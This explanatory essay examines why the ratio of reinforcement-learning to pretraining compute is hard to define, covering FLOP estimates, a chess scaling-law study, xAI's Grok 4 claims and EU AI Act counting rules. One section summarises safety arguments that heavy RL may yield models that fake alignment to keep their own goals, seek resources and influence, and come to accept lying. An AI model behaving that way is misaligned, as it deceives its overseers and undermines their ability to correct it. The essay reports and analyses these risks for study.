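# Why the ratio of reinforcement-learning to pretraining compute is ill-defined, and what it says about a model's dispositions

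## What the ratio compares and why people cite it

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first pretrain the model, which means training it to predict an enormous body of mostly human-written text. They then train it to behave in the ways they want, increasingly through reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model produces outputs, a grader scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network) to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The compute ratio is the computation used for a model's RL divided by the computation used for its pretraining.

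People cite that ratio to support a claim about a model's dispositions (stable tendencies such as honesty, or a readiness to cheat on tests). They argue that when RL is a small share of training, the model is fundamentally an imitator of human writing and gets its dispositions from that text. As the RL share grows, reward replaces text as the main influence, and the model ends up with whatever dispositions score well. On this view, a model with a ratio of 1% is a different kind of system from one with a ratio of 100%. Some form of the claim may be right, but the argument depends on the ratio having a definite value and on that value being related to dispositions.

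### Four stages, two objectives

*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2026) describes language model training as a sequence of phases. Each phase has a dataset and an objective, and starts from the previous phase's final weights. This description makes it easy to see how little changes between some phases of the usual pipeline.

In pretraining the dataset runs to trillions of tokens. For a text x₁, x₂, … the algorithm lowers the next-token loss

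L(θ) = − Σₜ log pθ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where θ stands for the weights and pθ(xₜ | …) for the probability that the model gives to the token that in fact came next. The loss falls when the model puts more probability on the real continuation, so the weights move towards whatever makes the corpus less surprising. Where the corpus is a quarrel on a web forum, that includes a decent model of the people quarrelling.

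Midtraining has no standard definition, as Liu and colleagues point out, but it usually means further training with the same loss on a smaller, more selective mixture of mathematics, code, and text in the form of instructions and answers. The result is the base model. Everything after that is called post-training.

Supervised fine-tuning, the usual start of post-training, also uses the same loss as pretraining. The data are prompts paired with good responses, and the loss covers only the response tokens, with the prompt as context. According to an explainer from PyTorch, the project behind a widely used machine-learning library, fine-tuning can run on the same software as pretraining with one setting changed. It uses far less data, at most a few million examples, or a few billion tokens.

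Only with RL does the objective change. There is no text to match. The model gets a prompt q, writes an output y and receives a score R(q, y), and the algorithm raises the expected score

J(θ) = E[R(q, y)], with y drawn from pθ(· | q).

RLHF Book's *The Rise of Reasoning Models* gives a small example. The prompt asks for the sum of the primes below 20, and the model works out an answer. A program then compares that answer with 77 and gives a reward of 1 if they match, regardless of how the working reads.

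SemiAnalysis' *RL Systems Mind the Gap* describes Group-Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) as the open-source standard for this kind of training. The model makes several complete attempts, called rollouts, at the same prompt. The algorithm gives each rollout an "advantage", which is its reward measured against the rest of the group. It then makes rollouts with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable.

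The two objectives are more alike when written as gradients than their formulas suggest. The gradient of J is the average, over the model's own rollouts, of A(y) · ∇ log pθ(y | q), where A is the advantage. Without the factor A, this is the ordinary next-token update applied to text that the model wrote itself. In that sense, an RL update is imitation of the model's own text, weighted by A, which can be positive, zero or negative. This is one reason it is hard to define which training counts as RL.

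### From tokens to FLOPs

Developers seldom publish how much compute each stage used, so outsiders estimate it in floating-point operations (FLOPs) from the number of parameters N (also called weights) and the number of tokens D. Reiner Pope, chief executive of the chip startup MatX, went through the arithmetic of training and serving models in an April 2026 lecture on the Dwarkesh Podcast. *Reiner Pope*, the host's set of flashcards on the lecture, explains where the factors in these estimates come from.

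Running one token through the network takes 2 FLOPs per parameter, one for a multiplication and one for an addition. Training on that token also requires a backward pass, which takes 4 more because it computes gradients for both matrices in every multiplication. Pretraining therefore takes about 6ND FLOPs, where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Many current models use only some of their parameters for each token. In Pope's example, DeepSeek V3 uses about 37 billion of its roughly 700 billion. The estimate also leaves out attention, the operation that lets a token draw on earlier tokens. Pope treats the compute for attention as small, though it grows with the length of the text and RL rollouts can be long.

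RL also takes compute to generate the rollouts, about 2N FLOPs per token, because generation needs only forward passes. Training on every token of every rollout adds a forward and a backward pass, another 6N, for a total of about 8N. The flashcards give a range of 2N to 6N because they count the forward pass once. Real runs can fall anywhere between only generating rollouts and training on every token, since not every rollout has to yield an update. For example, when every attempt in a GRPO group gets the same score, the advantage is zero for all of them, and the developer can skip the training pass.

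Take a model with N = 10¹¹ active parameters and D = 10¹³ tokens of pretraining, and give it 10¹² tokens of rollouts, all of which go into training:

- Pretraining: 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOPs
- RL: 8 × 10¹¹ × 10¹² = 8 × 10²³ FLOPs

The ratio is 13%, or 10% if the forward pass is counted only once. If a developer generated the same trillion tokens but trained on almost none of them, the ratio would be slightly above 3%.

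### A share that has been growing

For a long time, RL's share of training compute was too small to argue about. *RLHF Book* cites Yann LeCun's picture of machine learning as a cake, with pretraining as the bulk, fine-tuning as the icing and RL as the cherry on top, and adds that with the training of agents, RL may now be more than a cherry, at least in compute. In a review of the year quoted by Willison (2025), Andrej Karpathy called RL on automatically checkable tasks, such as mathematics and code, the de facto new major stage of 2025. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, SemiAnalysis reported that laboratories still generally spent little on RL compared with pretraining, and asked what kept RL spending from matching and exceeding it. The report included a slide by Dan Roberts of OpenAI with the caption "Where the labs want to go". xAI has since claimed that it used as much compute for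 RL as for pretraining in Grok 4.

A rule of thumb in the flashcards also points to parity. If a developer can trade pretraining, RL and the cost of serving the finished model against one another, the cheapest way to reach a given quality is to spend roughly the same amount on each. The flashcards describe this as a naive expectation, and I agree, but it explains why people who haven't seen any lab's accounts still expect the ratio to rise.

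How high it stands today, hardly anyone outside the laboratories can say. Steven Byrnes, a researcher on AI safety, published *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* in July 2026 with a vaguely remembered figure of more than 50% for the share of training compute that goes to RL on checkable tasks. A reader answered that an AI system had guessed nearer 20% when he put the question to it. Byrnes replied that his own figure had no reliable source, changed it to 20%, and asked anyone who knew more to come forward. (These are shares of total training compute; a share of 20%, if pretraining were all the rest, would be a compute ratio of 25%.)

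### Selection or erosion

None of this would interest people who study the safety of AI if they agreed about what RL does to a model's character.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that post-training mostly selects among characters the network has already learned. A network has to learn to simulate the people in stories, speeches and forum threads to predict those texts, they argue, and by the end of pretraining it can play a vast number of characters. In their account, post-training draws out and refines one of these, the Assistant, whose traits then largely account for how the product behaves. *Persona selection model*, Anthropic's shorter statement of the view, describes the Assistant before post-training as pure roleplay and says the basic picture stays the same afterwards.

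Part of their evidence comes from models' internal activity, which researchers can break down into features that each track a concept. The tools that find these features in a base model typically still work on the same model after post-training. Marks and colleagues also cite Lu and colleagues, who found a direction in this activity that marks how far the model is in character as an assistant. The same direction exists in the base models, where it seems to stand for assistant-like humans. In a separate test, Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with half a sentence about a secret goal, and the model completed it with the goal of making paperclips. This is the stock goal of runaway machines in writing about AI, and they find it extremely implausible that any part of Claude's post-training would have encouraged it. They acknowledge a possible bias in the evidence, since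 current methods may detect only the concepts that survive from pretraining.

They expect training to reuse characters the model has already learned, rather than build something new, because reuse is easier. A base model already contains flexible machinery for simulating agents with goals, and post-training mostly targets behaviour that some human-like character could show. They do not claim that RL can only reuse what a model already has. Networks that start from random weights have reached superhuman play at chess and Go through RL alone, without human examples, so those networks cannot be relying on a persona learned from people. They say it is poorly understood how much language models learn from scratch in post-training, and cite one study in which models struggled to learn ciphers that are rare in pretraining data and another in which small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess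 puzzles from scratch.

They concede that they expect massively larger post-training to provide opportunities for goal-directed behaviour that belongs to no persona, which is why the ratio is of interest. They add that post-training grew substantially during 2025 and that they had not found this made their model a worse guide to behaviour. They call this an intuitive impression, and it should be given no more weight than that.

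*Alignment Pretraining* (2026), by Tice and colleagues, argues that pretraining typically accounts for most of the compute and data, so tendencies that a model acquires early may be difficult to overwrite. Anyone who accepts this argument should presumably worry when pretraining's share changes.

Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, does worry. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, from November 2025, he accepts that relatively small amounts of RL draw out a persona the base model already contained, and he thought models were still largely in that regime. But he expects enough RL of the right kind to favour coherent agents that gather resources and influence. Models that can pursue long-term goals, such as an AI chief executive, would be lucrative. Doing such work well takes a coherent agent, and resources and influence help with almost any long-term goal. Most agents of this sort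 would have a reason to pretend to share their developers' aims in order to keep their own. Once they pretend successfully, training on outcomes no longer puts pressure on their real aims. At the start of 2024, Hubinger had given this path a 20 to 25% chance of being catastrophic, compared with 10 to 15% for RL that accidentally selects a bad persona.

His threshold depends on the kind of task as well as the amount of RL. A trillion rollout tokens of school mathematics and a trillion of running simulated companies give the same ratio, but only the simulated companies would worry him much.

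In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, developers first succeed in giving their model a helpful, harmless and honest identity. Training for agency, which comes to use more compute than pretraining, then gradually distorts that identity. The model stops counting convenient phrasing as dishonest and comes to accept lying where a task requires it. Habits that once served the user, such as gathering information or flattering people, become goals in themselves.

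The evidence that anything like this has begun is weak. *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models*, a post from April 2026, notes that reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that models write before an answer, can become harder for people to read under enough RL pressure, and takes this as a sign that RL does more than choose among personas. In a comment under *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems*, also from 2026, one reader makes an informed best guess, without measurements, that a drive towards reward is one place where RL now outweighs the differences in character training across all current models.

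In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, Byrnes argues that, in theory, an hour of chip use conveys orders of magnitude less information in RL than in imitative learning. A reader objected, rightly it seems, that most of the information from pretraining is facts like which pastry a particular bakery is known for, which have no bearing on safety, while goals and dispositions might require very little information. Byrnes broadly agreed, but added that pretraining supplies some of the goals too. For example, a base model that continues "I'm cold" with putting on a coat is already most of the way to seeking warmth.

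### What a ratio needs before it has a value

If enough RL does erode the dispositions a model gets from pretraining, the ratio of RL to pretraining compute looks like a way to measure how close a given model is to that point. Calculating the ratio requires deciding which updates count as RL, how far back in the model's lineage to count, and which unit of compute to use.

Suppose a developer has a model attempt a million problems, keeps the attempts that reach the right answer, and trains another model on them with the next-token loss. The loss function is that of imitation, but the developer selected the text by reward, and in terms of the gradient above the procedure resembles RL with a weight of 1 on the right answers and 0 on the rest. The compute used to generate the attempts could count toward the numerator, the denominator or neither, and so could the compute used to train on them.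 The definition of the ratio also doesn't specify where to count midtraining and supervised fine-tuning.

The lineage problem arises when one company builds on another's model. *Notes on Midtraining* (Wolfe, 2026) describes how Cursor, which makes a programming tool, built Composer 2 by giving an existing model, Kimi-K2.5, more next-token training on mostly code, then brief supervised fine-tuning, and then RL. Dividing Cursor's RL compute by the compute for its own next-token training gives one ratio. Adding Kimi-K2.5's original pretraining to the denominator lowers that ratio, and counting any RL in Kimi-K2.5's own past would raise it again. A model trained on text from earlier models also has those models in its lineage, even if it shares no weights with them.

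The ratio also depends on the unit, and the 13% above was measured in FLOPs. Chips perform far fewer FLOPs per second when a model writes than when it processes a whole text at once, because they have to reload the weights from memory for each new token. The rate during writing is a third of the full rate in one flashcard exercise and about a fifth in another. If training runs at the full rate, the RL in the example takes 20% as much GPU-time (hours of chip use) as pretraining at the first rate and 27% at the second. The ratio is far smaller when measured in information. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, written for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Toby Ord estimates that a token of pretraining text can reveal at most about 16 bits, or about 11 once the model knows how common each token is. A pass-or-fail reward reveals at most one bit per rollout. If the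 rollouts in the example average 10,000 tokens, there are 10⁸ of them, so RL supplies at most 10⁸ bits against roughly 10¹⁴ from pretraining, or about one part in a million. Both numbers are upper bounds, and the one for pretraining is loose because a partly trained model can already predict much of what it reads.

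## A chess experiment in which the ratio is well defined

Those choices are nearly settled for one set of tiny models that can only play chess. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained these language models with the usual pipeline, using chess moves in place of words. They wanted to know how to divide a fixed compute budget between pretraining and RL, so they had to measure both in the same unit across 36 combinations of the two.

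### From human games to puzzles

The pretraining corpus is 54 billion tokens of fast games that people played on the website Lichess in 2022. Each move takes four tokens (the piece, the square it leaves, the square it reaches, and a flag for special cases such as check), and the vocabulary has 81 tokens. Li and colleagues pretrained models at ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters. For their main results, they ran RL from several pretraining checkpoints at each of four sizes (20M, 50M, 200M and 680M).

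RL uses chess puzzles, which are positions with a single correct line of play. The model and the environment, which plays the opponent, alternate moves until the line is complete or the model plays a wrong move. The reward is 1 if every move matches the solution and 0 otherwise. The algorithm is GRPO, with eight rollouts per puzzle.

Supervised fine-tuning comes between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The pretrained models had seen moves but no reasoning, so reasoning traces had to be generated for this stage. A pretrained 200M-parameter model proposed continuations from each puzzle position. A program merged these into a tree and wrote out its branches one after another as a trace, made up of chess moves with no English. A verifier, such as the chess engine Stockfish, picked the best continuation as the answer. Models of every size then learned to reproduce the trace and answer with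 the next-token loss.

The researchers count FLOPs by the rules of thumb given earlier, except that each rollout token takes 10N FLOPs instead of 8N because it also passes through a frozen reference copy of the model. The algorithm uses the copy's scores to penalise the model for drifting too far from where it began. Running the frozen copy accounts for a fifth of the RL compute.

The ratio of RL to pretraining compute is well defined here for reasons that seldom hold for commercial models. The pretraining data contains only human games, apart from any in which a player secretly used an engine. The researchers removed every game that passed through a position in the puzzle sets, so the pretraining data contains none of the RL tasks. Each model starts from random weights and has one pretraining run followed by one RL run, and none learns from the outputs of an RL-trained model. All compute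 is measured in FLOPs.

Fine-tuning still belongs to neither term of the ratio. Li and colleagues subtract pretraining and fine-tuning from the compute budget and spend the rest on RL. They fine-tune each model with three passes over 33,000 puzzles, with every example padded or cut to a fixed length. That length is probably the 3,072-token context, which would make fine-tuning about 0.3 billion tokens per model, under 1% of the longest pretraining runs. But one 50M model released in Pre2Post-Chess-RL's *Chess-RL-Models* was pretrained on only 0.23 billion tokens, so its fine-tuning took more compute than its pretraining. Moving fine-tuning into the denominator would cut that model's ratio by more than half.

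This stage may not be pure imitation either, because the verifier selected the answers by outcome. The 200M model wrote the traces, so all the other models depend on its training too. If it was pretrained on the full corpus, that run alone took about ten times the FLOPs of the longest pretraining run for a 20M model. None of this harms the experiment, which compares runs that all used the same fine-tuning recipe. It would matter to someone who quoted the ratio of a single 20M model as a fact about that model.

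### The joint scaling law

The main result is a formula for the score after RL:

R(C_RL, N, T) = f(L(N, T)) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

R is pass@1 on puzzles of intermediate difficulty, the share that a model solves in a single attempt. N is the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens and C_RL the compute spent on RL. L is the pretraining loss, measured on human games excluded from the training data. C_ref is a reference amount of RL compute, 10²⁰ FLOPs. The bracket is zero when C_RL equals C_ref, so f is the score at that amount, and g is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute.

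The fitted f is roughly 0.03 + 130 · e^(−12.85 L). A model with a pretraining loss of 0.50 would solve 24% of the puzzles at the reference compute, and one with a loss of 0.45 would solve 43%. So a small improvement in predicting human moves is associated with a large improvement in solving puzzles after RL.

The slope g is a constant plus a term in log₁₀ T and a term in log₁₀ N. Li and colleagues refitted it four times, leaving out one model size each time. Across these fits, ten times as many pretraining tokens added 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points to the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute, and ten times as many parameters added 0.4 to 1.4. More pretraining therefore increases the gain from further RL, as well as raising the score at a given amount of RL.

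Across the runs, the rank correlation between pretraining loss and the score is −0.93 at a reference compute of 10¹⁶ FLOPs and −0.99 at 10²⁰, where −1 would mean that a model with lower loss always scores higher. The −0.99 needs a little caution because, by the study's own counting rule, a 20M model's longest RL run used less than 10¹⁹ FLOPs, so its score at 10²⁰ comes from extending a fitted line past the data. Tests on held-out runs are better evidence. When the researchers left out one run at a time and predicted it from N, T and C_RL alone, the typical error was about 2 percentage points. It rose to nearly 5 when they left out all runs of the largest models (680M) and predicted them from the smaller ones.

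This law doesn't include the compute ratio. Two models of the same size can both have a ratio of 25% even if the second got ten times as much pretraining and RL. The law predicts a higher score for the second because its loss is lower and its RL compute is larger. So even chess skill can't be predicted from the ratio alone.

Pretraining also continues to matter as the ratio grows. Only the 20M runs were long enough to show RL levelling off, and the researchers used them to estimate the score each model would reach with unlimited RL. The estimates ranged from 12% to 47% and were higher for models with lower pretraining loss. They come from a fit to ten small models, but they are evidence against the idea that enough RL eventually overrides the effects of pretraining.

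The content of pretraining also matters, and a FLOP count doesn't measure it. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) reports that general-purpose language models trained with RL on chess all levelled off far below expert strength. Its experiments point to the pretrained models' poor understanding of chess, which RL alone may not be able to fix. The ratio's denominator can therefore be very large even when a model has had almost no pretraining on the skill that RL is meant to teach.

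### Where the best split lies

For each model size and total compute budget, Li and colleagues looked for the best point to stop pretraining and use the remaining compute for RL. With small budgets, it was better to put more into pretraining, because RL from a weak starting point gained too little to compensate. As budgets grew, further pretraining helped less and the best split shifted toward RL. For the 20M model, RL's share of total compute in the best split rose from 5% to 32%. If fine-tuning compute is negligible, this means the ratio of RL to pretraining compute rose from about 5% to 47%.

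They also used the fitted law to search splits they had not run. The best RL share rose from about 20% for the 50M model to 28% for the 680M model, or RL-to-pretraining ratios of roughly 25% and 39%. Near the peak, the predicted score hardly changes with the split, so a range of shares does almost equally well, though that range moves upwards with compute. This gives some support to the expectation that RL's share will grow, but not to any particular figure for commercial models, and they warn against reading their numbers that way.

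All these optima are for pass@1. Under pass@16, a model gets sixteen attempts at each puzzle and succeeds if at least one is right. In the table in pavelslab-nyu's *Chess-SFT-Models*, which accompanies the released weights, a 50M model pretrained on 4.6 billion tokens scored 18.4% on pass@1 and 60.9% on pass@16 after fine-tuning and before any RL. If each attempt had an 18.4% chance of success on every puzzle, sixteen independent attempts would have solved about 96% of them. The model's chances must therefore vary widely between puzzles, so that it usually solves some and almost never solves many others.

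RL improved pass@16 much less. The 20M model gained quickly at first and then slowly, but the curves for larger models stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell slightly. Spending the same compute on more pretraining could do better. In the released table, a 50M model pretrained on 41 billion tokens instead of 4.6 billion reaches 68.3% on pass@16 without any RL. The best ratio for a given model and budget therefore depends on whether someone wants one reliable answer or can check sixteen.

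### Sharpening or extending

The gap between the two measures is central to a dispute over what RL adds to a model. Yue, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with their RL-trained versions on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models solved more problems when each model had one or a few attempts, but the base models solved more when each had many. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL had made good lines of reasoning more frequent, but that the base models could already produce them. Distillation, by contrast, could introduce new reasoning patterns from the teacher.

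Others disagree. Li and colleagues cite Yuan and colleagues, who found that RL combined pretrained skills into new ones, and Sun and colleagues, who saw sudden breakthroughs on some problems and complete failure on others. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), whose title echoes that of Yue and colleagues' paper, replies directly to them and claims that RL with a curriculum can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model.

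Chess allows a closer look because the probability a model gives every legal move can be estimated before and after RL. On easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already among the fine-tuned model's top three. On hard puzzles, it more often lifted a correct move from below 5% into the top three, but also more often reinforced a wrong move that was already the most likely while the correct move stayed unlikely. In one hard example, the pretrained model put about 95% of its probability on a wrong move. Fine-tuning spread that probability over many moves, and 750 steps of RL made the correct move the most likely, though one wrong move kept substantial probability.

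If RL only sharpened the fine-tuned model's move probabilities, raising them all to the same power and rescaling them should reproduce the RL model. For a 50M model after 750 steps, the best single power closed only 17% of the gap between the fine-tuned and RL models, so uniform sharpening is a poor description of what RL did.

That is a weaker conclusion than "RL finds new moves". A move with a probability of 4% counts as nearly absent in this analysis, yet sixteen independent samples would include it about half the time. Many of the moves that RL surfaced on hard puzzles could therefore have been within the earlier model's reach in the sense that Yue and colleagues meant. The chess results show that RL changes which moves a model prefers, and that the change varies by position. They don't show how often RL supplies a move that the model would never have tried.

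These results all concern skill. A puzzle score can't show whether a model is honest or would cheat on a test, and a chess model whose entire vocabulary is moves has little opportunity to do either. The nearest thing to a disposition in this literature is whether a model's written reasoning agrees with the move it then plays. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* compares fine-tuning datasets for a chess-playing language model. Fine-tuning on the best move alone led to the strongest play after RL, but the model's reasoning was inconsistent with the move it chose. Fine-tuning on sequences of several moves led to comparable play and faithful reasoning. This difference came from the fine-tuning data, and the compute ratio leaves out the fine-tuning stage.

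### The same test in mathematics

Li and colleagues then tried their approach on text. They pretrained a model of about 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens and saved it at intervals from 10 billion tokens onwards, 14 times by their count and 15 according to pre-to-post-olmo's *Math-Models*, where they released the weights. They fine-tuned each saved version on worked solutions to math problems, then ran RL on problems with checkable answers. As in chess, models with lower pretraining loss scored higher after RL, and those with more pretraining improved faster.

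The pretraining text, however, is no longer purely human. Seventy per cent of it comes from *Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025), a collection of web pages in which a language model has standardised the mathematical notation. The experimenters describe the other 30% as the midtraining corpus of Olmo 3, an open language model. They call it Dolma 3, a name that also covers Olmo 3's ordinary pretraining data, but their table of settings adds "Dolmino", the name of the midtraining mixture.

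About 8.3% of the tokens in that mixture are model-written reasoning traces, according to the breakdown in *Olmo 3* (2025), and some come from models such as o4-mini and QwQ that had already been through RL. If the researchers sampled the mixture evenly, their model read about 5 billion tokens of these traces in the stage counted as pretraining. Its fine-tuning stage had under half a billion tokens. Its longest RL run had 3,000 steps of 1,024 rollouts, with at most 3,584 tokens each, so it produced no more than 11 billion tokens. On that assumption, the traces counted as pretraining contain at least 45% as many tokens as the model wrote during that RL run. Neither term of the ratio includes the RL used to train some of the models that wrote them.

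This also makes the mathematics result harder to interpret. The version saved at 10 billion tokens had been trained on roughly a quarter of a billion tokens of traces, and the final version on about twenty times as many (excluding a short finishing run of the same length for all versions). The longer-pretrained models may have done better under RL because they had learned more mathematics, or because they had been trained for longer to imitate models that reason step by step. The chess runs avoid this problem because longer pretraining added only human games.

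## Grok 4's equal compute and the European rule for counting

Li and colleagues published enough detail for outsiders to recompute their ratios. Companies seldom do, although the Chinese developer DeepSeek has published a figure of over 10% for one of its models. When xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, it indicated that the model's RL had used as much compute as its pretraining. Nine days later, the European Commission published guidelines for adding up all the compute that goes into a model, a total that is much easier to define than xAI's comparison.

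### What xAI disclosed

xAI says in its launch announcement, *Grok 4* (2025), that it used Colossus, its 200,000-GPU cluster, to run RL "at pretraining scale". The announcement gives no FLOPs, GPU-time or ratio. The idea that RL and pretraining used equal compute comes mainly from a chart in the launch video, which Ord reproduces in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* The chart shows pretraining compute in white and RL compute in orange for recent generations of Grok. Ord takes it to suggest that Grok 4's RL compute had reached the level of its pretraining compute.

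xAI also claimed a tenfold increase, but accounts differ on what had increased. The company's announcement says only that the RL run used more than ten times as much compute as before, without naming the earlier run. The Information, a technology news site, reported that xAI had spent ten times as much compute on RL for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. According to Buntz (2025), in *xAI releases Grok 4, claiming Ph.D.-level smarts across all fields*, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba made the comparison with the RL compute of any rival model. Musk said in the same livestream that training had grown tenfold from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and tenfold again to Grok 4. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* likewise applies the figure to training as a whole.

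Musk's version doesn't fit the chart if he meant total compute. The launch slides show equal pretraining compute for Grok 3 and Grok 4. If pretraining took 100 units for each model, and RL took another 10 for Grok 3 and 100 for Grok 4, the total rose from 110 to 200, which is less than double. The Information's version fits the chart, and it implies that Grok 3's RL compute was 10% of its pretraining compute.

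Even that version is ambiguous, because xAI doesn't say whether the tenfold figure includes the sixfold gain in compute efficiency that it attributes to new infrastructure and algorithms. If it does, the chips may have done less than twice as much computation as before.

xAI also doesn't explain what it counted as RL. The orange part of the chart may or may not include fine-tuning on worked examples, running graders, and abandoned runs. Grok 3 and Grok 4 were sold at the same prices, and Vladimir Nesov, an outside commentator on AI compute, suggested that they might share a pretrained network. If xAI started Grok 4 from a version of Grok 3 that had already been through RL, that earlier RL arguably belongs in Grok 4's ratio too. At launch, xAI had not published a model card (the document in which developers usually describe a new model), which could have answered these questions.

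### Equal time, unequal FLOPs

Suppose everyone agreed on which runs to count. The two stages could still be equal in GPU-time without being equal in FLOPs. The formula that connects the two units appears in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025):

FLOPs = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilisation

GPU-time is the product of the first two terms. Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips reach, which drops while the model writes because the chips repeatedly reload its weights. Developers reduce this waste by having the model write many texts at once, so that each reload serves all of them. But the chips must also store intermediate results for the earlier tokens of every text. Rollouts in RL for reasoning can run to tens of thousands of tokens, so these results fill the memory and limit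 how many texts the model can write at once. A very large model leaves even less memory for these results.

Nesov estimated the difference from xAI's prices for Grok 4, which were $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Reading input resembles pretraining in how fully it uses the chips, and writing output resembles RL. Reading a token takes about as many FLOPs as writing one, but the company serving the model pays for chip time. If prices follow costs, writing a token takes five times as much GPU-time as reading one. Nesov inferred that if Grok 4's RL took as much GPU-time as its pretraining, it might have used only a fifth as many FLOPs.

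His example is a pretraining run of three months on 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each chip has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second, so at an assumed utilisation of 40% the run uses about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. Three months of RL on the same chips at 8% utilisation uses about 6 × 10²⁵. The ratio of RL to pretraining compute would then be 100% in GPU-time and 20% in FLOPs.

This is an outsider's inference, and a factor of five may be too large for RL as a whole because it treats the entire stage as generating tokens. A developer who trains on every rollout token also runs training passes, which take 6 FLOPs per parameter for each token, compared with 2 for generating it, and can use the chips about as fully as pretraining does. If the chips run at a fifth of the full rate when generating and at the full rate when training, they average half the full rate, and equal GPU-time means a ratio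 of 50% in FLOPs. Time spent waiting for slow rollouts, or for the programs that check them, would lower the ratio. The prices are also weak evidence because they include profit, and charging five times as much for output is fairly common in the industry, so the difference may partly be convention.

The conversion also depends on the hardware. A server with eight H200 chips has 1.1 terabytes of memory, while Nvidia's newer GB200 rack has about 13. The rack can run more long rollouts of a large model at once, which speeds up generating them more than it speeds up pretraining. A developer could therefore repeat the same training on newer chips and get a lower ratio in GPU-time without changing the resulting model.

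GPU-time is still the better unit for costs, and Ord argues that scaling up RL stops being cheap once it costs as much as pretraining. In his illustration, a tenfold increase in RL from 1% of pretraining's cost raises the total only from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining. Once the two stages are equal, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5, since (1 + 10) / (1 + 1) = 5.5. In November 2025, he thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hadn't quite reached equality but were probably close. If he is right about the cost, the ratio is unlikely to keep growing at its earlier pace.

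Even at equal compute, RL would give a model only a tiny amount of information compared with pretraining. In his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord estimates that the move to RL reduces what a model can learn per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. Late in pretraining, each token still offers about 3 bits. A pass-or-fail reward offers at most one bit per rollout, and only when the model succeeds half the time. That is 0.0001 bits per token for a rollout of 10,000 tokens, and a hundredth of that for the million tokens a long software task might need. The main objection, which Ord raises himself, is that some bits are more valuable than others, much as Byrnes's reader argued about dispositions. Success or failure at a task is nearly always relevant to that task, while the exact wording of a hasty forum comment seldom matters.

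### Adding up a total

The European Union's AI Act uses a model's training compute to decide which rules its provider has to follow. The Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, and further duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", such as assessing those risks and reporting serious incidents. It presumes that a model has the capabilities that put it in this class once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOPs. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold or of it becoming known that it will.

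The guidelines explain how to calculate this total. They aren't binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since 2 August 2026 that enforcement has included fines. The method of counting seems to be unchanged. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists no change to it among the amendments to the Act that took effect in July 2026. (The law firm gives 2026 dates for the guidelines, but they are dated 18 July 2025.) The threshold is more contested. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

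The European Commission generally asks providers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including any used directly to update its parameters. The AI Act gives pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. RL isn't among them, but it counts because it updates the parameters. Providers report the total in FLOPs and count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision.

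If synthetic data, meaning data generated by a model, isn't publicly accessible, the provider counts the compute used to generate it, including compute for samples it later discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples, trains on the best 10, and counts the compute for all 100. By the same reasoning, a developer would count every RL rollout, including those in groups where every rollout got the same score and the model therefore learned nothing from them.

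The European rule settles how to count the earlier case, in which a developer has one model attempt a million problems and trains another on the correct attempts. Suppose both models have 10¹¹ active parameters, each attempt takes 10,000 tokens, and half the attempts are correct. Generating the attempts takes 2 × 10²¹ FLOPs, and training on the correct half takes 3 × 10²¹. If the developer keeps the data private, both amounts count toward the second model's total, whether the procedure is classed as RL or imitation.

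Total training compute doesn't depend on whether a training stage counts as pretraining or RL. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10²⁴ FLOPs for pretraining, 8 × 10²³ for RL, and 4 × 10²³ for training the model to imitate reasoning traces with correct answers, which could be counted as either. The ratio of RL to pretraining compute is 12.5% if the imitation training counts as pretraining and 20% if it counts as RL, but the total is 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOPs in both cases.

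The Commission decides by convention what to leave out of the total. Providers needn't count evaluations, failed experiments that only added to their staff's knowledge, or the training of separate reward models. They also needn't count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because such data may be indistinguishable from other public data. Read literally, this means that a company must count the compute used to generate a set of reasoning traces only as long as it keeps them private.

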